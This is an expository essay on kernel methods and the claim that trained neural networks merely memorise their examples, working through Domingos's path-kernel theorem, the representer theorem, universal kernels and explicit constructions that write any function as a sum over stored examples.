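# Is It Trivial to Say That a Learned Function Is a Kernel Machine or a Memory?

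## Kernel machines and the claim that a trained network is a memory of its examples

A kernel machine makes a prediction by measuring how similar a new input is to each of the examples it learned from, which it keeps, and adding up the results. A neural network, the kind of system behind image recognition and chatbots, consists after training of a large array of numbers, called weights or parameters, and its users do not need to keep the examples. Several theorems nevertheless show that a trained network, or part of one, can be rewritten as a weighted sum over its training examples, and some researchers have concluded that the network only memorises and compares.

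The triviality objection is to that conclusion, not to the theorems. If almost any function can be written as a weighted sum over stored examples, then we learn nothing about a particular network from the fact that it can be written this way. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued similarly in the philosophy of mind that, on a loose enough definition of computing, almost any physical object computes almost anything. No single text seems to set out the whole objection. Its steps come partly from the mathematics of kernels and partly from the philosophy of computation.

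### Kernels and kernel machines

Learning a function from examples means taking a list of inputs with known outputs, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and finding a rule that also gives good outputs for other inputs. The inputs might be photographs, and the outputs, or labels, the names of the animals in them. A stored example is a training input, with its label, that the rule uses to compute an output. The query is the new input that needs a label. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, loosely describe the task as choosing a label for the query so that the pair resembles the training examples. This requires a measure of how similar two inputs are. A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that gives this similarity as a single number.

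Not every function of two inputs is a kernel. Hofmann and colleagues require K(x, x′) to be a dot product (multiply matching entries, then add) of two lists of features, one computed from x and the other from x′ by the same rule. They show that this is equivalent to two conditions on K alone. K must be symmetric, so that K(x, x′) = K(x′, x), and it must be positive semidefinite, meaning that for any finite set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j is at least zero. The literature often shortens "positive semidefinite" to "positive definite", as Cuturi (2009) explicitly does in *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning*.

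For example, when the inputs are numbers, the Gaussian kernel is K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which equals 1 for identical inputs and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. For the inputs 0 and 1, its values form a 2 by 2 table, called a Gram matrix, with rows (1, 0.61) and (0.61, 1). The sum in the condition is c₁² + 1.22c₁c₂ + c₂², which equals 0.61(c₁ + c₂)² + 0.39(c₁² + c₂²) and so is never negative. If 2 replaces 0.61, each input resembles the other more than it resembles itself. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = −1, the sum is then 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, so the table fails the condition.

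The requirement is still easy to meet. Sums and products of kernels are also kernels, and the definition does not require K to measure a similarity that a person would recognise.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, define a kernel machine as a function of the form

f(x) = b + a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ),

where b is a constant, K is a kernel, and the weights a₁, …, aₙ are real numbers that do not depend on the query x. Suppose the stored examples are the input 0 with label 1 and the input 1 with label 3, and take the Gaussian kernel with b = 0. Exactly one pair of weights reproduces both labels: a₁ ≈ −1.30 and a₂ ≈ 3.79. For the query 0.5 the machine then gives about 2.20. The example labelled 1 has a negative weight, although its label is positive, because one has to solve for all the weights together.

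The weights must not depend on the query x, because otherwise any function would fit the form. One could store a single example, set K equal to 1 everywhere, and let a₁ be the function's output at x.

### Smoothing and expansion

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers both speak of "kernel methods" and often mean different things. Shalizi (2026), in *How Statistics and Machine Learning Came To Have Two Different Kinds of Kernel Methods*, traces the confusion to the 1950s. Statisticians who wanted to know how much energy a radio signal carried at each frequency had very noisy data, and they smoothed it by averaging neighbouring values. In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson independently turned the averaging into a way of predicting labels:

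S(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) yᵢ, with wᵢ(x) = G(x − xᵢ) / Σⱼ G(x − xⱼ).

Here G is a probability density such as a Gaussian. The weights wᵢ(x) depend on the query and sum to one. They multiply the labels directly, so the output is always a weighted average of the labels.

Kernel machines in the sense of Bell and colleagues come from a separate line of work, on expansion. A sum of kernels with fixed weights is a compact way to write a sum of basis functions, which are simple curves that combine into complicated ones. The basis may be infinite, and with the kernel the user never has to compute it.

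The two methods give different predictions from the two stored examples above. At the query 0, smoothing with the same Gaussian gives 1.76, a blend of the labels 1 and 3, while the kernel machine gives 1. At the query 10, far from both examples, the smoother gives 3.00, almost exactly the label of the nearer example. The kernel machine gives practically 0 there because every Gaussian term is nearly 0. So no fixed weights can make a sum of these Gaussians equal the smoother, a result Shalizi leaves to his readers as an easy exercise.

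As a harder exercise he asks them to show that no two-argument kernel will do it. That is true if one must choose the kernel before the data arrive, but not if one may tailor it to the data afterwards. A kernel chosen in advance fails because the smoother is constant when there is a single stored example, so the kernel must be constant too, and it then cannot reproduce a smoother that varies between two different labels. Much of the dispute about trained networks is over whether tailoring the kernel to the data is legitimate.

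### Key-value memories

Computer scientists also use the name "key-value memory" for a store that one consults by similarity. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) explains that each item in such a memory has a key, used to find it, and a value, which holds its content. The system compares a query with every key and returns a combination of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches. The paper illustrates this with a book, where the index helps a reader find a subject but contains nothing about it, and the page holds the content.

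For example, a memory might store the value 10 under the key (1, 0) and the value 20 under the key (1, 1), and use the dot product to measure how well a query matches each key. The query (0.5, 0.2) scores 0.5 against the first key and 0.7 against the second, so the memory returns 0.5 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 19.

One can also get 19 without keeping a list, by multiplying each key by its value, adding the results to get (10, 0) + (20, 20) = (30, 20), and taking the dot product of that single vector with the query. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, use this equivalence to rewrite a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a table of weights, as a key-value memory of every input that reached the layer in training. They remark that the rewriting is not unique, as the example shows. Multiplying the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) by the values 30 and 20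 and adding the results also gives (30, 20), so these items give the same answer to every query, even though the first has a different value and the second a different key.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain key-value memories by design. Their "attention" step compares each piece of the current text with the pieces before it, which Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, identifies as kernel smoothing under a new name. But those keys and values come from the current text, so it is a separate and much bolder claim that a network is a memory of its training examples.

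### What Domingos concluded

To train a network by gradient descent, engineers measure its error on the training examples, shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) proves that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, the trained model's output at an input x equals b + Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ), whatever the model's architecture. The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, and b is the model's output before training. Under the kernel K, which Domingos calls the path kernel, two inputs are similar if the same small parameter changes moved the model's output at both inputs in the same way during training. Domingos concedes in a remark that his aᵢ and b depend on x, so his formula does not meet the definition that Bell and colleagues use, and they count this among its limitations.

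The formula is a mathematical result, but the interpretation comes from Domingos's abstract, which describes kernel machines as "a learning method that simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction". If deep networks are approximately equivalent to such machines, the description applies to them too. In an interview with his own university, the University of Washington (*Uncovering secrets of the "black box"*, 2020), he said more bluntly that gradient descent only memorises the training examples and compares new ones with them, a style of learning that dates from the 1950s. In the slides of his talk *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, he calls networks "just kernel machines with a particular kernel".

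Domingos thinks his result casts doubt mainly on the usual explanation for deep learning's success, which holds that a network learns useful ways of describing its data, whereas older methods depended on features that people designed by hand. He argues that a network's features are the gradients of a function that the engineer fixed in advance (a gradient lists how strongly the output responds to each parameter), and that gradient descent merely selects among them. In the interview he says that there is "not much representation learning going on" inside these networks. He also uses the result to explain why networks sometimes replay whole training examples, and why a slight change to a picture of a car can make a network label it an ostrich. He still sees value in networks, because an architecture lets its designer build knowledge of the problem into the kernel.

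A network that "memorises" its examples in Domingos's sense need not be able to give them back, as people ordinarily expect of a memory. An ordinary kernel machine has to keep its examples for as long as anyone uses it, and, according to *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025), the computation naively needed for each answer grows with their number. A trained network keeps no such list. Domingos's explanation is that the examples are added together in the weights, which he calls superposition. He compares this to computing 3 × 21 instead of 3 × 5 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 9. The analogy is fair to the mathematics, but 21 is also 1 + 8 + 12, so the original numbers can't be recovered from the sum alone.

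In the June 2026 slides *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*, Morel extends the formula to stochastic training and generative models, aiming to explain how networks handle inputs that were not in their training data.

### Language models as lookup tables

The interpretation matters most in the debate over large language models. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, frames the question as one about algorithms. Either representations, which are internal stand-ins for features of the world or of the text, partly drive a model's behaviour, or the behaviour comes entirely from memorisation and "stochastic table look-up", which retrieves stored material with an element of chance. On the lookup view, a language model is less plausible both as a model of human thought and as a thinker in its own right. It would be closer to Blockhead, an imaginary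 machine devised by the philosopher Ned Block. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes Blockhead as fetching every reply from a gigantic memory.

Yetman himself argues that representations play a part in how a trained network produces its outputs. But he objects that machine-learning researchers use "representation" so loosely that almost any causal step between input and output counts as one. He sets stricter conditions, including that the internal state must play a mechanistic role in robust behaviour. By contrast, Chollet and Watson, in the online edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, compare a trained model to a backward-looking database that fits past data and breaks down when the situation changes.

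People usually argue case by case about whether a network has merely memorised its examples. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) answer the charge of memorisation with an experiment on modular addition, where numbers wrap round as on a clock face. The network memorised sums early in training, later learned a general algorithm, and then removed the parts that had done the memorising.

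Domingos's theorem covers every model that gradient descent produces, so it seems to make all such evidence unnecessary. But that breadth is a problem for his reading of it. If the formula holds for the modular-addition network, it holds at every stage of training, and one can write the network as a weighted sum over its examples both while it was memorising and after it had stopped. An observer therefore cannot use the formula alone to determine which stage the network is in. The formula would be even less informative if it also fitted functions that nobody had trained, such as multiplication or a curve drawn freehand. Can any function be written as a sum over stored examples?

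## What the representer theorem and universal kernels prove

The representer theorem shows that the function that best fits a set of training examples, under a certain kind of penalty, is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training inputs. Weighted sums of a universal kernel can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a suitable domain, but their centres can be anywhere in that domain. Together, the two results therefore do not imply that every function is a sum over the training data, which is false for a kernel chosen in advance.

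### The function space of a kernel

Both results are about the functions that a kernel generates. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, build this collection as follows. Hold one input z fixed, and K(x, z) becomes a function of x alone, written K(·, z). For a Gaussian kernel it is a bump with its peak at z, so z is its centre. Now take every finite weighted sum of such functions, with centres anywhere among the possible inputs, whether or not there is a stored example there. Two sums f = Σᵢ αᵢK(·, zᵢ) and h = Σⱼ βⱼK(·, wⱼ) have the dot product

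⟨f, h⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢβⱼK(zᵢ, wⱼ).

The dot product of f with itself is never negative, because K is positive semidefinite. Its square root is the norm ‖f‖, which measures the size of f. Adding the limits of all sequences of sums that converge in this norm completes the kernel's function space, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

The proof of the representer theorem depends on the "reproducing" property. The dot product of f with the kernel centred at x is the value of f at x (⟨f, K(·, x)⟩ = f(x)), because when h is the single function K(·, x), the double sum reduces to Σᵢ αᵢK(zᵢ, x), which is f(x).

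The norm also limits how quickly a function f can change. Steinwart (2001) points out in *On the Influence of the Kernel on the Consistency of Support Vector Machines* that the outputs of f at two inputs x and x′ differ by at most ‖f‖ times a distance defined by the kernel, √(K(x, x) − 2K(x, x′) + K(x′, x′)). For a Gaussian kernel, this distance is close to 0 when the similarity K(x, x′) is close to 1. A function with a small norm therefore gives similar outputs for inputs with high similarity, which is a reason to prefer small norms when learning from few examples.

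### The representer theorem

Suppose a learner has n training examples, has already chosen a kernel K, and searches the function space of K for the f with the lowest value of

c(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) + g(‖f‖).

The cost c measures how badly f fits the examples. It may depend in any way on the labels and on the outputs of f at the training inputs, and it may be infinite, so the learner can insist on an exact fit. The penalty g may be any strictly increasing function of the norm. The inputs can be numbers, pictures, strings of text or anything else on which one has a kernel. Schölkopf and colleagues prove that every minimiser, meaning every f that attains the lowest value (provided this is finite), has the form

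f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ).

They credit the original version to Kimeldorf and Wahba, who used the average squared error as the loss and a penalty proportional to ‖f‖².

The proof begins with an arbitrary f in the function space. The sums over the training inputs, Σᵢ aᵢK(·, xᵢ), form a subspace, like a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space. So f = s + v, where s lies in the subspace and v is at right angles to it, meaning ⟨v, K(·, xⱼ)⟩ = 0 for every training input xⱼ.

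By the reproducing property, ⟨v, K(·, xⱼ)⟩ is the value of v at xⱼ. So v is 0 at every training input, and f and s have the same outputs there and the same training loss. The part v can affect the function only at inputs outside the training set.

Because s and v are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖v‖². If v is not zero, s has a smaller norm than f, and hence a smaller penalty with the same loss, so f is not a minimiser. Every minimiser therefore has v = 0 and equals s, the sum over the training inputs.

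This is useful in practice because a search through a space that may have infinitely many dimensions becomes a search for n numbers. This reduction is the basis of support vector machines, a family of kernel machines popular for classifying inputs. These usually include the constant b, and Schölkopf and colleagues cover that case with a second version of the theorem, which lets the learner add a constant without penalty. The minimiser is then b plus a sum over the training inputs.

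Without the penalty, replacing f by s no longer improves anything. At least one best-fitting function is still a sum over the training inputs, but many others are not. Dinuzzo and Schölkopf (2012), in *The representer theorem for Hilbert spaces*, show that, for a broad class of fitting problems that have minimisers, only penalties that never decrease as the norm grows guarantee a minimiser that is a sum over the training inputs. For example, if the learner penalises distance from a fixed function f₀ in the space instead of distance from zero, the best fit is f₀ plus a sum over the training inputs, and f₀ can be any function in the space.

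The theorem also assumes that a minimiser exists, which can fail. If the loss is e^(−f(x₁)) and there is no penalty, increasing f(x₁) always lowers the loss, so there is no minimiser for the theorem to describe.

### Two stored points

Take the kernel K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²), a narrower Gaussian than the one used earlier, and store the inputs 0 and 1 with labels 0 and 1. The target is f(x) = x, which agrees with both labels. Let the cost be zero for an exact fit and infinite otherwise, so that the minimiser is the function of smallest norm that passes through both points. By the theorem it has the form a₁K(x, 0) + a₂K(x, 1), and since K(0, 1) = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, the weights must satisfy

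a₁ + 0.37a₂ = 0 and 0.37a₁ + a₂ = 1.

The solution is a₁ ≈ −0.43 and a₂ ≈ 1.16. The table compares this machine with the target and with another function from the same function space, which has a third centre at 2 and equals 2 there. The weights of this other function are about −0.17, 0.38 and 1.86.

| Query x | Target f(x) = x | Centres 0 and 1 | Centres 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
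| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.42 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

The two-centre machine fits both stored examples exactly and stays fairly close to the target between them. Beyond them it falls back towards 0, as the earlier Gaussian machine did. At x = 2 it gives about 0.42 where the target is 2, and at x = 3 about 0.02 where the target is 3.

The three-centre function fits the two stored examples just as well and is much closer to the target at x = 2 and x = 3. It isn't a sum over those two examples, because only one pair of weights reproduces their labels, and that pair gives 0.42 at x = 2. In the proof's terms, it equals the two-centre machine plus a part v that is 0 at both stored inputs and about 1.58 at x = 2. The theorem rules it out as a minimiser because its norm is about 2.03, against 1.08 for the two-centre machine. Neither function's accuracy away from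 the stored inputs affects this result. The theorem therefore describes the functions that a particular procedure selects, and the same function space contains many others that fit the data equally well.

A minimiser need not reproduce the labels. For the same two examples, minimising the sum of squared errors plus ‖f‖² gives weights of about −0.10 and 0.52, and outputs of about 0.10 and 0.48 at the stored inputs.

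### At most n dimensions

Once the kernel and the n stored examples are fixed, only the n weights can vary. The sums a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ) therefore form a space of at most n dimensions, or n + 1 with an added constant. The dimension can be smaller than n. If K(x, x′) = xx′, for example, every such sum is a multiple of x, so the dimension is at most 1 however many examples are stored.

For the Gaussian kernel the dimension is exactly n. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, recall that the Gram matrix of this kernel is invertible whenever the stored inputs are all different. So for any labels on the stored inputs, exactly one set of weights reproduces them. A Gaussian kernel machine can therefore match any function at the n stored inputs.

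Once the two weights are chosen to match the outputs at 0 and 1, they determine the outputs at all other inputs. The functions x and x², and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, all have the values 0 and 1 at the inputs 0 and 1. The two-centre machine is therefore the same for all three functions, and it equals none of them. The possible triples of outputs at 0, 1 and 2 fill a three-dimensional space, but weighted sums over the two stored examples reach only a plane within it. That plane contains (0, 1, 0.42) but not (0, 1, 2).

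Real learning problems have far more possible inputs than stored ones. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels. A function that assigns a number to each picture is a list of about 10³⁰ numbers. With a fixed kernel and a million stored pictures, a kernel machine can produce only functions in a subspace of at most a million dimensions, and almost all functions on the pictures lie outside it.

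### Universal kernels

Universality is a property of the kernel alone. Steinwart calls a continuous kernel on a compact domain universal if functions from its function space can approximate every continuous function on the domain to any accuracy. For inputs that are numbers or lists of numbers, a compact domain is one that is bounded and includes its boundary, such as the interval from 0 to 3 with its endpoints. Micchelli, Xu and Zhang define universality using finite sums in *Universal Kernels* (2006). In their definition, a kernel K is universal if, for any compact set Z of inputs, any continuous function f on Z and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a finite sum a₁K(x, z₁) + … + aₘK(x, zₘ), with its centres in Z, that differs from f(x) by at most ε at every x in Z.

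The kernel is chosen first and cannot depend on f. The number of centres, their positions and their weights can all be chosen freely after f and ε are given. If two centres are not enough, one may add a third, as in the table, or a thousandth, and none of them needs to be a training example.

Micchelli and colleagues and Steinwart prove that Gaussian kernels are universal. The argument of Micchelli and colleagues uses an expansion into features, which for the kernel of the two-point example is

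exp(−(x − z)²) = Σₖ (2ᵏ/k!) · xᵏe^(−x²) · zᵏe^(−z²), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

So, apart from constants, the features of an input x are the powers 1, x, x², …, each multiplied by e^(−x²). Micchelli and colleagues show that a kernel is universal exactly when weighted sums of its features can approximate every continuous function. These features meet that condition. For any continuous function f on a bounded interval, Weierstrass's theorem gives a polynomial p(x) as close as we like to f(x)e^(x²). Multiplying both by e^(−x²), which is never more than 1, gives a weighted sum of features, p(x)e^(−x²), that is at least as close to f(x).

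Kernels with well-placed centres can also approximate these features. For k = 1, one centre sits at 0 with weight −1/h and another at a small distance h with weight 1/h. As h shrinks, the sum approaches 2xe^(−x²), which is twice the feature. At h = 0.01, the weights are −100 and 100. Such approximations rely on large weights of opposite sign that nearly cancel, which is hard to describe as weighing evidence from similar cases.

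For the Gaussian kernel, the centres need not be near the queries. Karvonen and Oates explain that the functions in its function space are analytic, so their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. Suppose all the centres must lie between 0 and 0.01. If a function in the space is orthogonal to every K(·, z) with z in that interval, the reproducing property makes it 0 throughout the interval, so it is 0 everywhere. Sums with enough centres between 0 and 0.01 can therefore approximate every function in the space arbitrarily closely, and hence every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 3. Yet the kernel's similarity between the query 3 and an example at 0 is e^(−9), about 0.0001.

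Karvonen and Oates regard this as a serious fault. In one of their illustrations, all the data lie in one corner of a square, and the Gaussian kernel gives predictions far outside that corner almost no uncertainty.

Many kernels are not universal. *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2023) gives the example of a Gaussian kernel that uses only the first coordinate of each input. No kernel with a finite number of features is universal. A universal kernel can give outputs with any pattern of plus and minus signs on any finite set of distinct inputs, but a kernel with d features can do this only for sets of at most d inputs. The kernel xx′ has one feature, so it is not universal.

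Universality also guarantees only approximation, not equality. A finite sum of Gaussians and f(x) = x are both analytic, so if they were equal on any interval, however short, they would be equal everywhere. They can't be, because the sum shrinks to 0 for large x while f(x) keeps growing. Infinite sums with finite norm can't equal f either, because, as *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) recounts, the function space of the Gaussian kernel contains no nonzero polynomials, including constants. Approximating such functions more closely requires ever larger norms.

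Finding the weights requires solving a system of equations with the Gram matrix, and Karvonen and Oates calculate how strongly rounding errors can affect the solution. For a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 2 and inputs evenly spaced between 0 and 1, eight inputs are enough to exceed what double-precision arithmetic can handle. The usual remedy is to add a small number to each diagonal entry of the matrix. This replaces the exact fit with a penalised squared-error fit, so the result is still a sum over the stored examples but no longer passes exactly through their labels.

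### Why the two results do not combine

The representer theorem and the theory of universal kernels both use the formula a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ). Micchelli and colleagues introduce it as the form of a function learned from data, then ask whether it can approximate any target "as the number of summands increases without bound". *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* (2010) also moves from the representer theorem to universality. The question is sensible, but x₁, …, xₙ mean different things in the two theories. In a learned function they are the training inputs, which the learner cannot choose after seeing the target, whereas in an approximation they can be chosen to suit the target.

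If the training set keeps growing until its inputs fill the domain, there will eventually be a training input close to every centre that an approximation needs. Steinwart uses universality to prove a result of this kind about support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel. As the number of randomly drawn examples grows, their error rate approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve, provided that the labels are free of noise or equally noisy everywhere and that the learner adjusts the penalty suitably. This result is about learning from ever more data, and it does not show that any particular function is a sum over the examples we now have.

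The representer theorem proves that the best penalised fit, within the function space of a kernel chosen beforehand, is a sum over the training data. It doesn't apply directly to a neural network, because gradient descent on a network's parameters doesn't in general search for such a fit, and Domingos had to prove his formula separately. Universality means that any continuous function on a compact domain can be approximated by a sum over some set of points. Sutherland remarks that people boast that neural networks "can do anything" more often than they say it of Gaussian kernels, though it is equally true of both, and that this doesn't guarantee a learning algorithm will find a good approximation in either case.

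Neither theorem shows that an arbitrary function can be written exactly as a kernel sum over a given set of training examples, which the triviality objection requires. With a Gaussian kernel and the training inputs 0 and 1, no choice of weights produces f(x) = x. The kernel xx′ produces it exactly from the same inputs, with a weight of 1 on the input 1, so the objection depends on being free to choose the kernel.

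## How to write any function as a sum over stored examples

The kernel xx′ reproduces f(x) = x from one stored example because it equals f(x)f(x′). The same construction works for any other function, and there are at least three more ways to write functions as sums over stored items. Each has a short proof. Depending on the method, the description of the function is in the kernel, the weights, a complete list of inputs, or keys and values that need not be related to training.

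### A kernel made from the function

Take any function f that assigns a number to each input, and let K(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′). This K is symmetric. It is also positive semidefinite, because the sum of cᵢcⱼf(xᵢ)f(xⱼ) over all i and j is the square of c₁f(x₁) + … + cₙf(xₙ). Lecture notes from UBC, the University of British Columbia, use the same argument for kernels with any number of features. Now store a single example x₁ at which f is not 0, and give it the weight 1/f(x₁). The machine's output at x is

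f(x)f(x₁)/f(x₁) = f(x).

The match is exact, whereas a universal kernel guarantees only an approximation. The function does not have to be continuous, and the inputs can be anything.

For example, let f(x) be 1 if the whole number x is prime and 0 if it is not. Then K(x, x′) is 1 when both numbers are prime and 0 otherwise. A machine that stores only the number 7, with weight 1, classifies every whole number correctly. For the query 97 it computes K(97, 7) = 1, and for 91, which is 7 × 13, it computes K(91, 7) = 0.

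This machine fits the description of a system that memorises data and compares new inputs with it. But computing K(97, 7) requires working out whether 97 is prime, which is the question the machine is supposed to answer. Storing 2 or 13 instead of 7 would not change any output.

The kernel K(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′) determines f except for its overall sign. K(x, x) is f(x)², which gives the size of each output, and the sign of K(x, x′) shows whether the outputs at x and x′ have the same sign. The stored label only determines whether the function is f or −f. In the primality example, no output is negative, so the label isn't needed.

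Storing more examples can make the machine look more like a learner. If each stored xᵢ has the weight f(xᵢ)/(f(x₁)² + … + f(xₙ)²), the sum is still f(x). When the stored examples are 7, 8, 11 and 13, each prime has weight 1/3 and 8 has weight 0. The query 17 resembles the three stored primes, and their contributions add up to 1. Each contribution repeats the same test of whether 17 is prime, so the sum only looks like a vote among similar cases.

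If 8 is the only stored example, the recipe fails, because K(x, 8) is 0 for every x. Another kernel would not help, because a sum over stored examples that is 0 at every stored input is 0 everywhere. By the reproducing property, the squared norm of a sum R = Σᵢ aᵢK(·, xᵢ) is Σᵢ aᵢR(xᵢ). If R is 0 at every stored input, its norm is 0, so R is 0 everywhere.

Adding a constant b removes this obstacle. If b differs from f(x₁), the kernel (f(x) − b)(f(x′) − b), with weight 1/(f(x₁) − b) on x₁, gives f(x) − b, and adding b gives f(x). For primality with 8 as the stored example and b = 1, the kernel is 1 when neither number is prime and 0 otherwise, the weight is −1, and the output is 1 − K(x, 8). So every function is a kernel machine by the definition Bell and colleagues use, and any single input can be the stored example. The definition does not restrict how one chooses the kernel.

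It would not help to insist on a richer kernel. The kernel f(x)f(x′) has only one feature, so its function space contains nothing but multiples of f. But consider

K(x, x′) = xx′ + exp(−(x − x′)²) − exp(−(x − 1)²)exp(−(x′ − 1)²).

The last two terms together form a kernel, the dot product of the two inputs' Gaussian features after removing from each the part that points along the features of the input 1. The whole expression is a sum of two kernels, so it is a kernel too. When x′ = 1, the last two terms cancel, leaving K(x, 1) = x, so one stored example with weight 1 gives f(x) = x exactly. The kernel is still universal, because we can approximate any continuous function h by taking the multiple of x that agrees with h at 1 and using the Gaussian part to approximate the difference.

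The kernel f(x)f(x′) appears in the machine-learning literature as an ideal. In *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues consider sorting inputs into two classes, with y(x) equal to +1 or −1. They say y(x)y(z) would be the ideal kernel for this task if one already had the labels, and they grade other kernels by their alignment with it. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between a kernel's Gram matrix and the matrix of products yᵢyⱼ, with each matrix treated as a long list of numbers. The ideal kernel scores 1. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) on the inputs 0 and 1 scores 0.97 if the two labels are the same and 0.24 if they differ.

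Cristianini and colleagues also adjusted kernels to increase their alignment with the labelled part of a dataset, then measured alignment on the rest. On breast cancer data with half the examples labelled, alignment on the other half rose from 0.084 to 0.181. With a fifth labelled, alignment rose from 0.072 to 0.273 on the labelled examples but fell from 0.081 to 0.034 on the others. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) similarly scores candidate kernels against a target kernel derived from the labels, and reports that several of its methods consistently outperform weighting all the candidates equally.

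According to the *Kernel Target Alignment* documentation for Shark, a machine-learning library, a feature map that sends each class to a single point "most probably means heavy over-fitting". The primality kernel has this property, since all primes have the feature 1 and all other numbers have the feature 0. It avoids over-fitting only because its designer used the definition of a prime, which covers every number, instead of a finite list of labels.

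### Weights that change with the query

Suppose someone has already chosen the kernel, without regard to f. If the weights may depend on the query, any kernel will do as long as K(x, x₁) is never 0. Let

a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁),

and a₁(x)K(x, x₁) equals f(x) for every x. The constant kernel with the weight f(x), which came up with the definition of a kernel machine, is a special case.

For a less obvious case, take the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²), the function f(x) = x² and the stored input 0. At the query 3, the similarity is about 0.000123, so the weight must be about 72,900 for their product to equal f(3) = 9. The weight cancels the kernel's contribution, so the whole description of f is in the weights, which include a separate number for every possible query.

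With several stored examples, one can also divide the credit among them in any way. If the shares s₁, …, sₙ add up to 1 and aᵢ(x) = sᵢf(x)/K(x, xᵢ), the output is f(x) whether one example has the whole share, two have half each, or two have shares of 3 and −2. Such a formula therefore doesn't justify the claim that a particular example is responsible for an output.

This matters for Domingos's theorem because its weights depend on the query. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, set out the proof in detail. One step multiplies and divides each example's term by the path kernel K(x, xₙ), and the quotient becomes the weight aₙ(x), whose dependence on x they find "difficult to interpret". The algebra resembles the construction above, but these weights can't be chosen freely. Each is an average over training of how strongly the loss responded to the output at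 xₙ, weighted toward moments when x and xₙ were more similar.

*The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) leaves open whether formulas with such weights describe a wider class of models than kernel machines do. If the weights could be any function of the query, the class would include every function, even with a fixed kernel and one stored example. How much wider Domingos's class is depends on how training restricts his weights.

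Domingos notes that one can move the loss into the kernel instead, which makes every weight −1. The kernel then contains the information that made the weights depend on the query.

### Storing every input

Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and all of them are stored. Let K(x, x′) be 1 when the two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. K is positive semidefinite because, for distinct inputs, the sum in the definition is c₁² + … + cₙ², which is never negative. (If an input repeats, its coefficients are added before squaring.) If each stored input xᵢ has weight f(xᵢ), then for any query x, every term is 0 except the one for x itself, so the output is f(x).

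This is a lookup table. Its function space is the set of all lists of n numbers, with the ordinary dot product. The complex version of this space is the first basic example in Paulsen and Raghupathi's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*.

The kernel here is the same for every function, so it contains no information about any of them. All the information is in the weights, which are the labels. For the primes up to 1,000, the table needs only 168 entries, because the other 832 numbers have weight 0. This machine returns 0 for 1,009, which is prime. The machine that stores only the number 7 classifies 1,009 correctly, because its kernel contains a rule for primes.

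Other kernels also work when every input is stored. On the domain {0, 1, 2}, for example, the function with three Gaussian centres in the earlier table equals f(x) = x exactly. The Gaussian kernel can match any function on a finite domain this way because its Gram matrix is invertible. But the formula then needs one weight for each input, so it is no shorter than a list of the outputs. For the black-and-white pictures in the earlier example, it would need about 10³⁰ stored pictures.

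### A linear layer as a memory

Let W be the matrix, or table of weights, by which a linear layer multiplies its input x. Choose as keys any set of vectors v₁, …, v_d that have length 1, are at right angles to each other, and are as many as the entries of x. Then x = (v₁·x)v₁ + … + (v_d·x)v_d, and multiplying both sides by W gives

Wx = (v₁·x)Wv₁ + … + (v_d·x)Wv_d.

This is a key-value memory with keys vₖ and values Wvₖ. W is therefore a sum of outer products, which are tables formed by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another. We can always choose the keys so that the values are also at right angles to each other, which gives the singular value decomposition.

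The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) can be written as a memory using its singular value decomposition. With the lengths absorbed into the values, the keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the values are (2, 2) and (1, −1). The query (0.5, 0.2) has dot products of 0.7 and 0.3 with the keys, so the memory returns 0.7 × (2, 2) + 0.3 × (1, −1) = (1.7, 1.1), the same result as multiplying the query by the matrix. A memory with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the values (3, 1) and (1, 3) also returns this result. None of these keys has to be a training example, and a layer with random, untrained weights can be rewritten in the same way.

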